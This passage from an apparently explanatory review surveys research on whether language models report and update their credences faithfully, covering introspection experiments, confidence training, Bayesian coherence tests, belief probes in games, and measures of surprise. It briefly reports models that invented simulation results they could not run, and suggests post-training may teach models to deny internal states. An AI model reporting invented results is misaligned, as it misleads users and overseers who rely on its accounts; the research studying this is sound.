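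The model still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Success also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Agents usually express surprise or doubt without being given any such explanation.

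Later work on open models supports the basic effect but suggests a narrower interpretation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that the effect is highly sensitive to the prompt but persists after controlling for a tendency to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to many different disturbances and suppress a default "no". Naming the concept relied largely on separate mechanisms in later layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models that detect injections cannot reliably distinguish them from comparable manipulations of the input text. This suggests that the models detect anomalies in general.

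These experiments show that a model's words can depend on its internal state without the model having to infer that state from its own earlier output, which sceptics did not previously have to accept. But detecting anomalies is a limited form of access. A model with this ability could truthfully write that something is odd and still have no way to read off its credence that a test will pass.

The ability appears to come from post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model family, training on example replies did not fix this. False alarms fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that removing the direction associated with refusals raised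 Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, though with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. Ordinary post-training may therefore both create some access to internal states and train models to deny it.

### Training stated confidence to match

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) used direct preference optimisation to bring models' stated confidence closer to token probability. The models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then made a copy of each response, replaced the stated confidence in the copy with the token probability of the chosen answer letter, and trained the model to prefer the copy to the original.

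| Model | Average gap before | Average gap after | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 points | 48.9 points | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 points | 44.0 points | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Only Gemma improved on both measures. Its stated confidence and token probabilities already lay mostly between 90% and 100%, and Zhang and colleagues warn that training may partly have reinforced this pattern. A model that stated 95% every time would have a small gap if its token probabilities were nearly always close to 95%. The rise in rank correlation suggests that Gemma's stated confidence also came to follow differences in its token probabilities more closely, but at 0.42 the match is still loose.

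The training also changed the answers. Mistral's accuracy on one dataset fell from 33% to 21%, while Llama's on another rose from 47% to 64%. The target numbers came from the models before training, so the trained models' token probabilities may no longer match them. Using token probabilities as the target is also questionable. If a model's ratings normally draw on an assessment that token probabilities barely explain, as Kumaran and colleagues found, then this training changes what the ratings reflect instead of making them reflect that assessment more faithfully.

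Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, chose a different training target for Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan and success criteria. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on false answers.

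The planned experiment failed. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so 95% was almost always the right number to state in the remaining training set.

After seeing this failure, Cacioli dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence numbers reached an AUROC of only 0.501, so practice at stating numbers does not explain the gain. The model trained on the unshuffled numbers stated either 5% or 95% for almost every question. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Cacioli treats the result as exploratory and does not claim that the model's ability to monitor itself improved.

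According to Cacioli, the targets come from the model's own samples and not from an external judge of correctness. But deciding which samples are correct requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a target of 5%, even though its consistency would suggest a high credence. The training therefore pushed stated confidence towards accuracy. When the model was confidently wrong, this could make its stated confidence a worse report of what it had believed.

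### A report or only a correlation

A model trained in either way might have learned only which topics usually produce wrong answers, such as obscure composers. Its stated confidence would still be useful, and it would depend on the model's activations, since the network has to recognise the topic. But it would have no particular connection to the credence that shapes the model's answer or its later actions.

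Researchers could test for that connection by repeating the swap experiment on a trained model, transplanting activations from a question the model had judged hopeless into an easy one. The model's stated confidence should fall if it reports an internal estimate, but stay about the same if the model learned it from the topic. Another test would train a similar model on the first model's targets. If the second model predicted the first model's errors equally well, producing the numbers would not require access to the first model's states. Binder and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that this comparison did not control for how similar the models were.

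Researchers can also create a causal link between a model's activations and its stated confidence. For each question, Miao and Ungar used their probe to estimate the chance of a correct answer, then steered the model by the amount needed to make it state that number. Mistral's ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.351 to 0.033. The stated confidence depended on information in the activations because software outside the model read that information and set the steering. Users would get a more accurate number, but it would not be the model's own report of an internal estimate.

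Whether a trained model reports an internal estimate or has only learned to associate confidence with particular kinds of question should matter most on unfamiliar tasks, where those associations stop being useful. The AUROC of Cacioli's successful model was 0.774 on trivia but 0.616 on MMLU, a set of academic questions absent from the training. The model may have relied on learned associations, but it may also have reported an internal estimate that was less informative on academic questions. A probe on the same questions could help distinguish these explanations. If the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones well, the information would be present in the model but missing from its stated confidence.

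## Whether beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires

An agent could report its credences faithfully and still revise them badly, for instance by ignoring a failed test or dropping a good hypothesis after one odd result. Researchers look for such failures by checking static coherence, the martingale condition and the size of each update. Each check detects only some of these failures, so an agent can pass one and fail another.

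### Credences that permit a sure loss

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that its repair works and 0.5 that it doesn't. If it treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the repair works, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if the repair fails. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends 1.10, gets back 1, and loses 0.10 either way. If its credences had added up to 0.9, someone could have bought both tickets from it at those prices, and it would again have lost 0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when an agent's credences break a basic law of probability.

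Filbry, Melo and Gal (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026) looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in three models' answers to forecasting questions, such as whether a forthcoming film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Under the three rules tested, a model had to give an event the same probability however it was described, give a full set of exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 1, and never rate a narrower event as more probable than a broader one containing it. When each question came in a separate conversation, the answers allowed a sure loss in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions came in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

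Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that all conversations share. A less generous reading is that a model that has already written "60%" for an event can get "40%" for its opposite by subtraction, which would make its text coherent even if its separate estimates were not. Either way, the result complicates asking for credences before and after evidence in separate copies of a conversation. Some of the difference between the two answers may be incoherence that was there before the evidence arrived, and researchers need to measure that incoherence before they attribute the difference to updating.

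The share of scenarios that permit a sure loss doesn't measure how large the losses are, since credences that add up to 1.01 permit one, as do credences that add up to 1.5. Credences can also be coherent at each moment without changing as Bayes' rule requires. An agent could hold credences of 0.6 and 0.4 before a decisive test and keep them afterwards, and no set of bets placed at a single moment would guarantee it a loss.

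### The martingale condition

A Bayesian agent cannot expect its credence to move in a particular direction. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that its repair works, and expects a test to pass with a probability of 0.6. If a pass would raise its credence to 0.9 and a failure would lower it to 0.4, the average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, which is where it started. If a failure would instead lower it to 0.2, the average would be 0.62, and the agent ought to have reduced its credence before running the test. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves in this way a martingale:

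expected credence after the next observation = credence now

The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities for the possible observations, so the test doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. However, the test is easy to pass, and even an agent that ignores all evidence does so. An agent also passes if it raises its probability for a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 when a fair coin unrelated to the claim lands heads and lowers it to 0.1 when the coin lands tails.

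Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the condition to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, one letter to a line, and recorded the probability it gave each option before each new letter. The only new text was the model's own answers, so a Bayesian's probabilities should have stayed level on average. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers sampled separately from the model.

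Kim and colleagues present this as more favourable than the results of Falck and colleagues, who in 2024 found violations in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a level average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. A model that repeated letters in proportion to how often they had already appeared would meet the full condition without assessing which answer was right. The early drift is more informative about agents, whose context fills up with their own output, because it shows that a few of this model's own guesses were enough to shift its probabilities without any new information.

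### Observed and required shifts

Neither test checks whether a particular piece of evidence moved a credence by the right amount. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule from a multiplication of odds into an addition, which makes the amount easy to state:

observed shift = log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds)

required shift = log(likelihood ratio)

A perfect Bayesian's beliefs always shift by the amount Bayes' rule requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) proposed the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between observed and required shifts over many pieces of evidence. It is 1 if the observed shifts are exactly proportional to the required ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

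An agent's shifts in belief can be proportional to the required shifts but still be far too small or too large. An agent with a credence of 0.5 that receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should move to 0.8, which raises its log odds by log 4, or 1.39. If it moves only to 0.6, its log odds rise by log 1.5, or 0.41, which is 29% of the required shift. An agent that always made 29% of the required shift would have a correlation coefficient of 1, and so would an agent that always moved three times too far. To tell them apart, researchers fit a straight line to the observed shifts plotted against the required ones. The slope should be 1, but it is 0.29 for the first agent and 3 for the second.

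A slope can also mislead without the correlation, because

slope = correlation × (spread of observed shifts / spread of required shifts)

where spread means standard deviation. A slope of 0.3 might therefore come from a cautious agent whose small shifts follow the evidence closely, or from an erratic one whose large shifts hardly follow it at all.

### Larger models are more coherent

Imran and colleagues calculated the coefficient for models from five families, using the probabilities the models assign to text. In one category, the rival hypotheses are different favourite authors a speaker might have. The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability that the speaker expresses a preference for social observers after naming Austen. The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after the speaker expresses that preference. Each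 comparison is between two authors, such as Austen and Shakespeare. There were 6,460 comparisons across ten categories.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Shifts in the right direction | Slope | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.351 | 0.477 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.329 | 0.595 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.381 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.457 | 0.739 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.390 | 0.667 |
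| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.482 | 0.743 |

The coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. But all the slopes were below 1, and between these two GPT-2 models the slope fell while the coefficient rose. Dividing the slope by the coefficient gives the spread of a model's shifts relative to the spread Bayes' rule requires. For the largest Qwen model this is 0.482 / 0.743, or about 0.65, so its shifts were about two thirds as large as they should have been. Scatter accounts for the rest of the shortfall in its slope.

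Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-update, though the slope was lower where the text of the evidence was less probable. Measurement error may explain part of the under-updating, because the required shifts are noisy estimates taken from the probabilities of whole phrases. Noise in this horizontal variable flattens a fitted line even when the updating is perfect.

Under this experiment's definitions, Bayes' rule holds only if the odds between two authors are the same whether the text names the author or the preference first. People care about the order of their sentences, so a model that predicted human writing perfectly could score below 1. The safest conclusion is that larger models treat the two orders more alike. Imran and colleagues doubt whether the probability of a phrase is a good proxy for the beliefs that guide action. They tested no post-trained models and none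 above 15 billion parameters. Another study, by Fluri and colleagues in 2023, reported no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues attribute this to an error measure that penalises confident predictions.

### Updating as a calculation

Reasoning traces make a large difference when a model has the numbers it needs. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory in which a model must identify which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to from the results of six experiments. The prompt contains the prior and every probability needed to derive the likelihoods, so each step has one correct posterior. They also used Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody can list the true likelihoods for all animals and questions, so the reference posterior combines the model's own probabilities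 for each answer. A model with inaccurate beliefs about animals could therefore still pass if its conclusions followed from those beliefs.

Without a reasoning trace, all five open models in the experiment diverged sharply from the reference after a few observations. By the end, they gave the right answer over 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. The three models that could also reason before answering came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld when they did so. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions about animals.

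In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods have no exact formula. The models recognised that they needed a simulation, but they could not run one and sometimes reported invented results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

This is good evidence that current models can apply Bayes' rule to stated numbers, but weaker evidence about their own credences. A student who solves a textbook problem about a rare disease calculates a posterior without changing any belief about a patient. ProteinWorld resembles the textbook problem, whereas an agent whose program crashes has no table giving the probability of that crash under each possible fault. The animal game is closer to an agent's situation because the model has to supply the likelihoods itself. Even the best model was consistent in that game for only about ten observations.

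### Three games of hidden information

Sobotka and colleagues tracked the internal and stated beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B through whole games in which the models had to infer hidden facts.

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose action A or B at the same time and collect points from a payoff table. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds. In some versions, the model instead has to work out the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.
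- In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The hidden facts are the other players' cards.
- In The Chameleon, four players each say one word related to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know it. The chameleon tries to infer the word, while the others try to identify the chameleon.

For each hidden fact, the researchers compared a probe's prediction with the model's answer to a direct question. The probe was more accurate than the answer for the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium, the opponent's card and the chameleon's identity, but less accurate for the secret word. The researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe for the secret word, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word.

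The comparison somewhat favours the probes. For the matrix games, a probe could learn from about 2,600 games labelled with the right answer, while the model answered without such training. Still, the difference between the probes and the model's answers persisted when Sobotka and colleagues changed the action labels, reordered the prompt, and presented the matrix game as a meeting between chief executives.

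Internal beliefs became less accurate as the inference took more steps. In the easiest condition, the prompt gave two possible opponents and how often each played A, and probes on the larger models identified the opponent in over 75% of games. When each opponent had different habits in red and blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. It was no better, and sometimes close to chance, when the model had to derive the opponents' strategies from two payoff tables. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the simplicity of the original probes probably doesn't explain it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason before they answer, stated more accurate beliefs in the second condition than in the first.

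The models also retained some rounds better than others. By round 15, a probe could learn to recover the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's activations much faster than actions from the middle rounds. If an opponent's habits never change, every round is equally informative, so a Bayesian would weight them all equally. But an action that is hard to decode may still have influenced the model's estimate, so this pattern suggests but doesn't show that Llama weighted the rounds unequally.

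### Coherence that decays

Sobotka and colleagues measured updating in the matrix game by comparing how beliefs about the opponent's type changed after each action with the change Bayes' rule required. In one of their prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63, so each A has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25 in favour of the second type. A player who began at even odds should have a credence of 0.69 in the second type after one A, and 0.84 after two.

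In the first rounds, internal beliefs had a much higher coherence coefficient than stated ones. Llama's slope was also close to 1, so its updates were about the right size as well as in the right direction. The coefficients for both internal and stated beliefs then declined. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix game and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix game also fell below 1, so it increasingly under-reacted to what its opponent did.

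Weaker evidence cannot explain the decline in the matrix game, because an A is equally strong evidence in rounds 1 and 12. Part of the decline might occur because credences near certainty are hard to measure. A likelihood ratio of 2.25 moves a credence of 0.5 to 0.69 but a credence of 0.98 only to 0.991, and a probe trained to tell two types apart may barely detect the second change. In poker and The Chameleon, the required shifts depended on a language model's own estimate of how players would act with each hidden card or identity, so they are a less reliable standard for comparison.

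GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline in their stated beliefs, although it was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only their developers can check whether their internal beliefs decayed too. If an agent works through dozens of steps, a test covering only its first few observations will probably overstate how well it updates.

### Choices that fall short of beliefs

A model may form a good estimate and then make little use of it. In one of the payoff tables from the matrix game, action A earns the model 5.0 points if the opponent plays A and 8.8 if the opponent plays B. Action B earns it 8.6 and 0.4. If q is the model's credence that the opponent will play A, the expected payoffs are

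A: 5.0q + 8.8(1 − q)

B: 8.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

These are equal at q = 0.7, so the model should play A whenever its credence is below 0.7. It doesn't need a precise estimate, since credences of 0.3 and 0.6 lead to the same choice.

This helps explain why acting on the decoded beliefs would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games, as reported earlier. Acting on Llama's decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy, but its actual play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Sobotka and colleagues found that the models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated. The result held when they replaced each model's mixture of actions with its single most probable action.

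Part of the shortfall came from Llama's preference for the letter A, which had nothing to do with strategy. When A was the best action, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B much less when B was best. After the researchers swapped the labels, Llama preferred whichever action was now labeled A. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed how the models played, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs.

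Steering gave direct evidence that the beliefs had some influence on play. Sobotka and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a different hidden fact and checked whether it then played more as it did when that fact was true. It did in about 70% of matrix-game trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%.

Good play did not depend on an accurate belief about the opponent's type. Llama chose the best response in 94% of cases in the condition with two payoff tables, where its belief about the opponent's type was least accurate. It may have responded directly to the past actions and the payoffs, without first inferring the opponent's type. A model may therefore behave sensibly without relying on the hidden fact that a researcher chooses to probe.

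GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, had a smaller gap between belief and choice. It would still have received higher payoffs by acting on its stated beliefs in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

### Small shifts, large shifts and erratic ones

The matrix games suggest that models mainly under-react to evidence, but in other settings they over-react. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, up to 100 flips of a biased coin. After each flip, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to heads on the next one. After k heads in n flips, the Bayesian answer is (k + 1) / (n + 2), the formula used earlier for repeated sampling. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often moved towards 0 or 1 when the evidence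 supported a much more moderate estimate.

The overshoot may come partly from the prompt, which told the models to predict the next flip. As with repeated sampling, a model that picks the more likely answer could put nearly all its probability on "heads" while holding an accurate estimate of the coin's bias. Asking models for the bias itself would help distinguish this from a wrong estimate. According to Samanta and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that with enough flips, models' predictions can approximate the exact posterior, and that the remaining error came from the prior rather than the updating. Samanta and colleagues think their own results show that such agreement depends heavily on circumstances.

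Smaller models also gave visibly different estimates depending on whether the same flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or together in one prompt, although Bayes' rule requires the same estimate in both cases. The difference was smaller in larger models.

In a second task, Samanta and colleagues gave the models a user's film ratings and asked which of four types of viewer the user was, and how the user would rate another film. They compared the models' probabilities with the Bayesian ones by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, scaled here so that 0 means identical and 100 means no overlap. The distance for viewer type fell from 61.4 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 45.4 for the 70-billion-parameter one, but the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. By this measure, the larger model was worse at using what it inferred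 about the user to predict ratings, even though it identified the viewer type better. However, some distance was inevitable, because the Bayesian probabilities were calculated from the full distribution of ratings for each type, while the models were given only averages.

Conversation can distort how models accumulate evidence. In another of their tasks, models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute. They were less inclined to blame the person describing it when a simulated user told the story in conversation than when they read the same facts passively. The bias was strongest early in the conversation, and larger models reduced it as relevant details came out.

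The most erratic updating comes from a study of two-player poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B for 1,084 beliefs about its opponent's hand and compared them with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The correlation between the model's updates and the Bayesian ones was about 0.06, and the updates were between three and six times too large. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the Bayesian figure was 66%.

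If "three to six times" is the ratio of the two spreads, the slope would be between 0.18 (0.06 × 3) and 0.36 (0.06 × 6). Imran and colleagues measured similar slopes in their smaller models, whose shifts followed the evidence fairly well but were too small, so Llama's play would have looked cautious from the slope alone.

Ilanyan and Jain describe updates of nearly constant size, whatever the strength of the evidence. Such an agent overreacts to an unusual but barely informative event. Suppose an opponent makes an unusual bet that is only 1.2 times as likely with a strong hand as with a weak one. A player at even odds should move to a credence of 0.55 in a strong hand. If the player's shift in log odds is five times as large as it should be, the odds become 1.2⁵ to 1, or about 2.5 to 1, and the credence rises to 0.71. The same agent can underreact to a highly informative bet. Because its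 shifts have little to do with the evidence, they tend to cancel out over a hand, which would explain why Llama's beliefs stayed slightly closer to the posterior that ignored the opponent's actions.

Measured from its activations, the same model's updates early in the matrix game were about the right size. At least two differences could explain the contrast. The matrix game's prompt listed how often each type of opponent played A, whereas in poker the model had to work out how someone would bet with each hand. The poker study also relied on the model's answers when asked for its beliefs, and early in the matrix game such answers were less coherent than the beliefs measured from its activations.

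*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracks updating in Twenty Questions by recording the probability a model gives to the hidden object after every turn. This measure suits the game because, if every reply is truthful and determined by the hidden object, that object's probability should never fall. In most other settings, a correct update can lower the probability of the truth, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Qwen3 models struggled to update even when the experimenters controlled for question quality, which suggests that asking good questions was not their only difficulty.

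### Training and written beliefs as repairs

Fine-tuning seems to help on the task it covers. In the same Twenty Questions study, fine-tuned models made coherent updates that they could not make before. Kim and colleagues report that training with a penalty for drift made repeated answers more stable without reducing accuracy. Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), trained models on the behaviour of an ideal Bayesian assistant. According to Samanta and colleagues, this training improved the models' recommendations to users over several rounds, but the evaluation mostly measured whether the models chose the same items as the Bayesian assistant.

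Agreement on choices is a lenient test of updating. A trained model could recommend the right flight or hotel even if its beliefs differed somewhat from the assistant's, just as credences of 0.3 and 0.6 lead to the same move in the payoff table above. A stricter evaluation would measure the model's credences before and after each piece of evidence and report the correlation and slope, preferably on a kind of problem the model was not trained on.

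Another approach is to have the agent write down its belief. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, an agent that searches for evidence about future events. It records a probability and a summary of the evidence so far, and a language model revises this record at each step. The system then averages several attempts and corrects the result for known biases. It outperformed the leading public methods on 400 questions, and experiments with five underlying models indicated that the written record, the averaging and the correction all contributed.

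Those results concern the accuracy of forecasts and don't establish that each revision was the right size. Despite the system's name, no step makes the language model apply Bayes' rule when it revises the probability. The forecasts might be good even if the individual updates were not, because the averaging could cancel erratic revisions and the final correction could compensate for consistent under-reaction.

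Unlike training, a written record keeps the agent's earlier credence in its context as an explicit number, and the next revision starts from it. This may bring some of the coherence that Filbry and colleagues saw when models answered related questions in a single conversation, and they also recommend that agents carry an explicit belief state. The record also lets an observer calculate the observed shift at every step without interrupting the agent. However, the written number may not determine the agent's next action. In the matrix games, a belief in the prompt affected the models' actions more than the same belief in their activations did, but the models still made poor choices when the prompt included it.

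## Surprise as a measurable quantity

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) presents 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. It introduces them with the example of someone who sees fresh snow after a forecast of sun. They may feel surprised because the prediction was wrong, or because they now trust the forecast less. An agent's remark that a result was surprising is just as ambiguous, so a researcher has to decide which quantity to compare it with. Four are useful for language models: the surprisal of a token, the surprisal of an outcome, excess surprise and Bayesian surprise.

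### Surprisal of tokens and outcomes

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability an observation had beforehand. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, so an observation with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. Natural logarithms give it in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. For a token,

surprisal of token = −log₂ p(token | text so far)

Katz notes that calling a model "surprised" in this sense describes only a probability and does not liken the model to a person.

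Token surprisal depends on wording as well as content. Suppose an agent gives a test a probability of 0.8 of passing, and a tool then reports that the test "prevailed", a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.0001. The token carries 13.3 bits, although the news is what the agent expected. The surprisal of an outcome removes this effect by adding up the probabilities of all the ways to report it:

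surprisal of outcome = −log₂ P(outcome) = −log₂ Σ p(wording)

A pass then carries 0.32 bits of surprisal and a failure carries 2.32 bits, regardless of the wording of the tool's output. Researchers cannot list every possible wording, so in practice they estimate P(outcome) with one of the elicitation methods described earlier, such as repeated sampling.

### Excess surprise

If a million lottery numbers are equally likely, the winning number carries 19.9 bits, but so would any other number. Nobody finds the result of an ordinary draw astonishing. Excess surprise allows for this by subtracting the entropy H, which is the surprisal the agent should have expected on average:

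excess surprise = −log₂ P(outcome) − H, where H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The excess is zero for every number in a fair draw. For the test, H is 0.72 bits, so the excess is 1.60 bits for a failure and −0.40 bits for a pass. These values average to zero when weighted by the agent's own probabilities.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, make the same point with a dartboard on which every spot is equally likely to be hit. They also discuss Residual Information Surprise, a related measure that subtracts the surprisal of the most probable outcome instead of the average surprisal. It gives 0 bits for a passed test and 2 bits for a failed one. They object that only an omniscient observer could identify the most probable outcome. This objection applies if the measure uses the true probabilities, but an agent's surprise depends on its own probabilities, which a researcher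 can estimate.

### Bayesian surprise

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise by how far an observation changes beliefs. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later credences from the earlier ones:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h | observation) × log [P(h | observation) / P(h)]

The sum covers all rival hypotheses h and is zero if no credence changes. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". One wow equals one bit and corresponds to doubling the credence in one hypothesis.

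For a single claim, the hypotheses are that it is true and that it is false. If a credence rises from 7/32 to 25/32, the Bayesian surprise is

(25/32) × ln(25/7) + (7/32) × ln(7/25) = (18/32) × ln(25/7) ≈ 0.72 nats, or 1.03 bits

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on eight people who watched clips of street scenes, television and video games. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places that scored as more surprising than average. The figure was 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at simultaneously. The measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which was based on detecting outliers. This is good evidence about attention but weaker evidence about what people mean by "surprising", because Itti and Baldi modelled simple visual features, not the viewers' beliefs about the scenes.

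### Cases that separate the quantities

In the table below, someone has a credence of 0.001 that a lottery with a million numbers is rigged. If it is rigged, the organiser's sister wins half the time. In the other two cases, a test passes exactly when the claim is true.

| Observation | Surprisal of outcome (bits) | Excess surprise (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's number wins | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.0, about rigging |
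| The sister's number wins | 11.0 | −9.0 | 9.9, about rigging |
| A test with a 0.8 chance of passing passes | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3, about whether it passes |
| A test settles an even question | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0, about that question |

The stranger's win is the least probable event in the table, but it leaves belief in a fair draw almost unchanged. The sister's win raises the credence in rigging from 0.001 to 0.998. Her win has a lower surprisal than the stranger's because the possibility of rigging made her number more likely than any other. The test that settles a 50-50 question has a surprisal of only 1 bit, but it moves belief from 0.5 to certainty.

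The excess of −9.0 bits for the sister's win looks absurd because it treats each of the million numbers as a separate outcome. If the outcomes are instead "the sister wins" and "someone else wins", the excess is about +11 bits. A researcher measuring an agent's excess surprise therefore has to divide the outcomes in a way that matters to the agent's task, and should do so before seeing what the agent writes.

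Bayesian surprise in turn depends on the choice of hypotheses. Itti and Baldi give the example of data that are very improbable under both of two hypotheses. Such an outlier carries very little surprise because it does little to show which hypothesis is better. Repetition also reduces Bayesian surprise. A shower of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, although each new pattern is as improbable as the last.

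For an agent that updates by Bayes' rule, an equation in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* connects surprisal with Bayesian surprise:

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + remaining surprisal

The remaining surprisal is how improbable the observation still is, on average, under the hypotheses the agent now believes. For the sister's win it is about 1 bit, because even a rigged draw would have given her only a 50% chance. For the stranger's win it is nearly the full 19.9 bits.

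Remaining surprisal can't be negative when the possible outcomes are discrete, so an observation can't change a Bayesian's beliefs by more bits than its surprisal. This limit can be used to check an update without knowing the likelihoods. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to seeing a warning, sees it, and raises its credence that a library is out of date from 0.5 to 0.9. The warning's surprisal is 0.15 bits, but the agent's belief changed by 0.53 bits. No likelihoods could justify that change, since Bayes' rule allows a credence of at most 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

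### AutoDiscovery

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses changes in a model's beliefs to guide automated research. Most such systems start with a user's question, but AutoDiscovery receives only a dataset and a budget, and looks for hypotheses whose test results change the model's beliefs.

Several copies of a language model, mostly GPT-4o, share the work on each hypothesis. They propose an analysis, predict its outcome, write and run the Python code, interpret the output and review whether the analysis tested the hypothesis. Another copy then judges whether the hypothesis is true, answering true or false 30 times from the hypothesis alone and 30 times with the results in its prompt.

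If k₁ of the first 30 answers and k₂ of the second 30 are "true", the system represents the two states of belief as

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 31 − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 61 − k₁ − k₂)

The distribution for the later belief combines the answers given before and after the results. With 6 "true" answers before and 24 after, separate estimates would have means of 7/32 and 25/32, as in the calculation above. Pooling the answers gives Beta(31, 31), so the mean for the later belief is 0.5 instead of 25/32.

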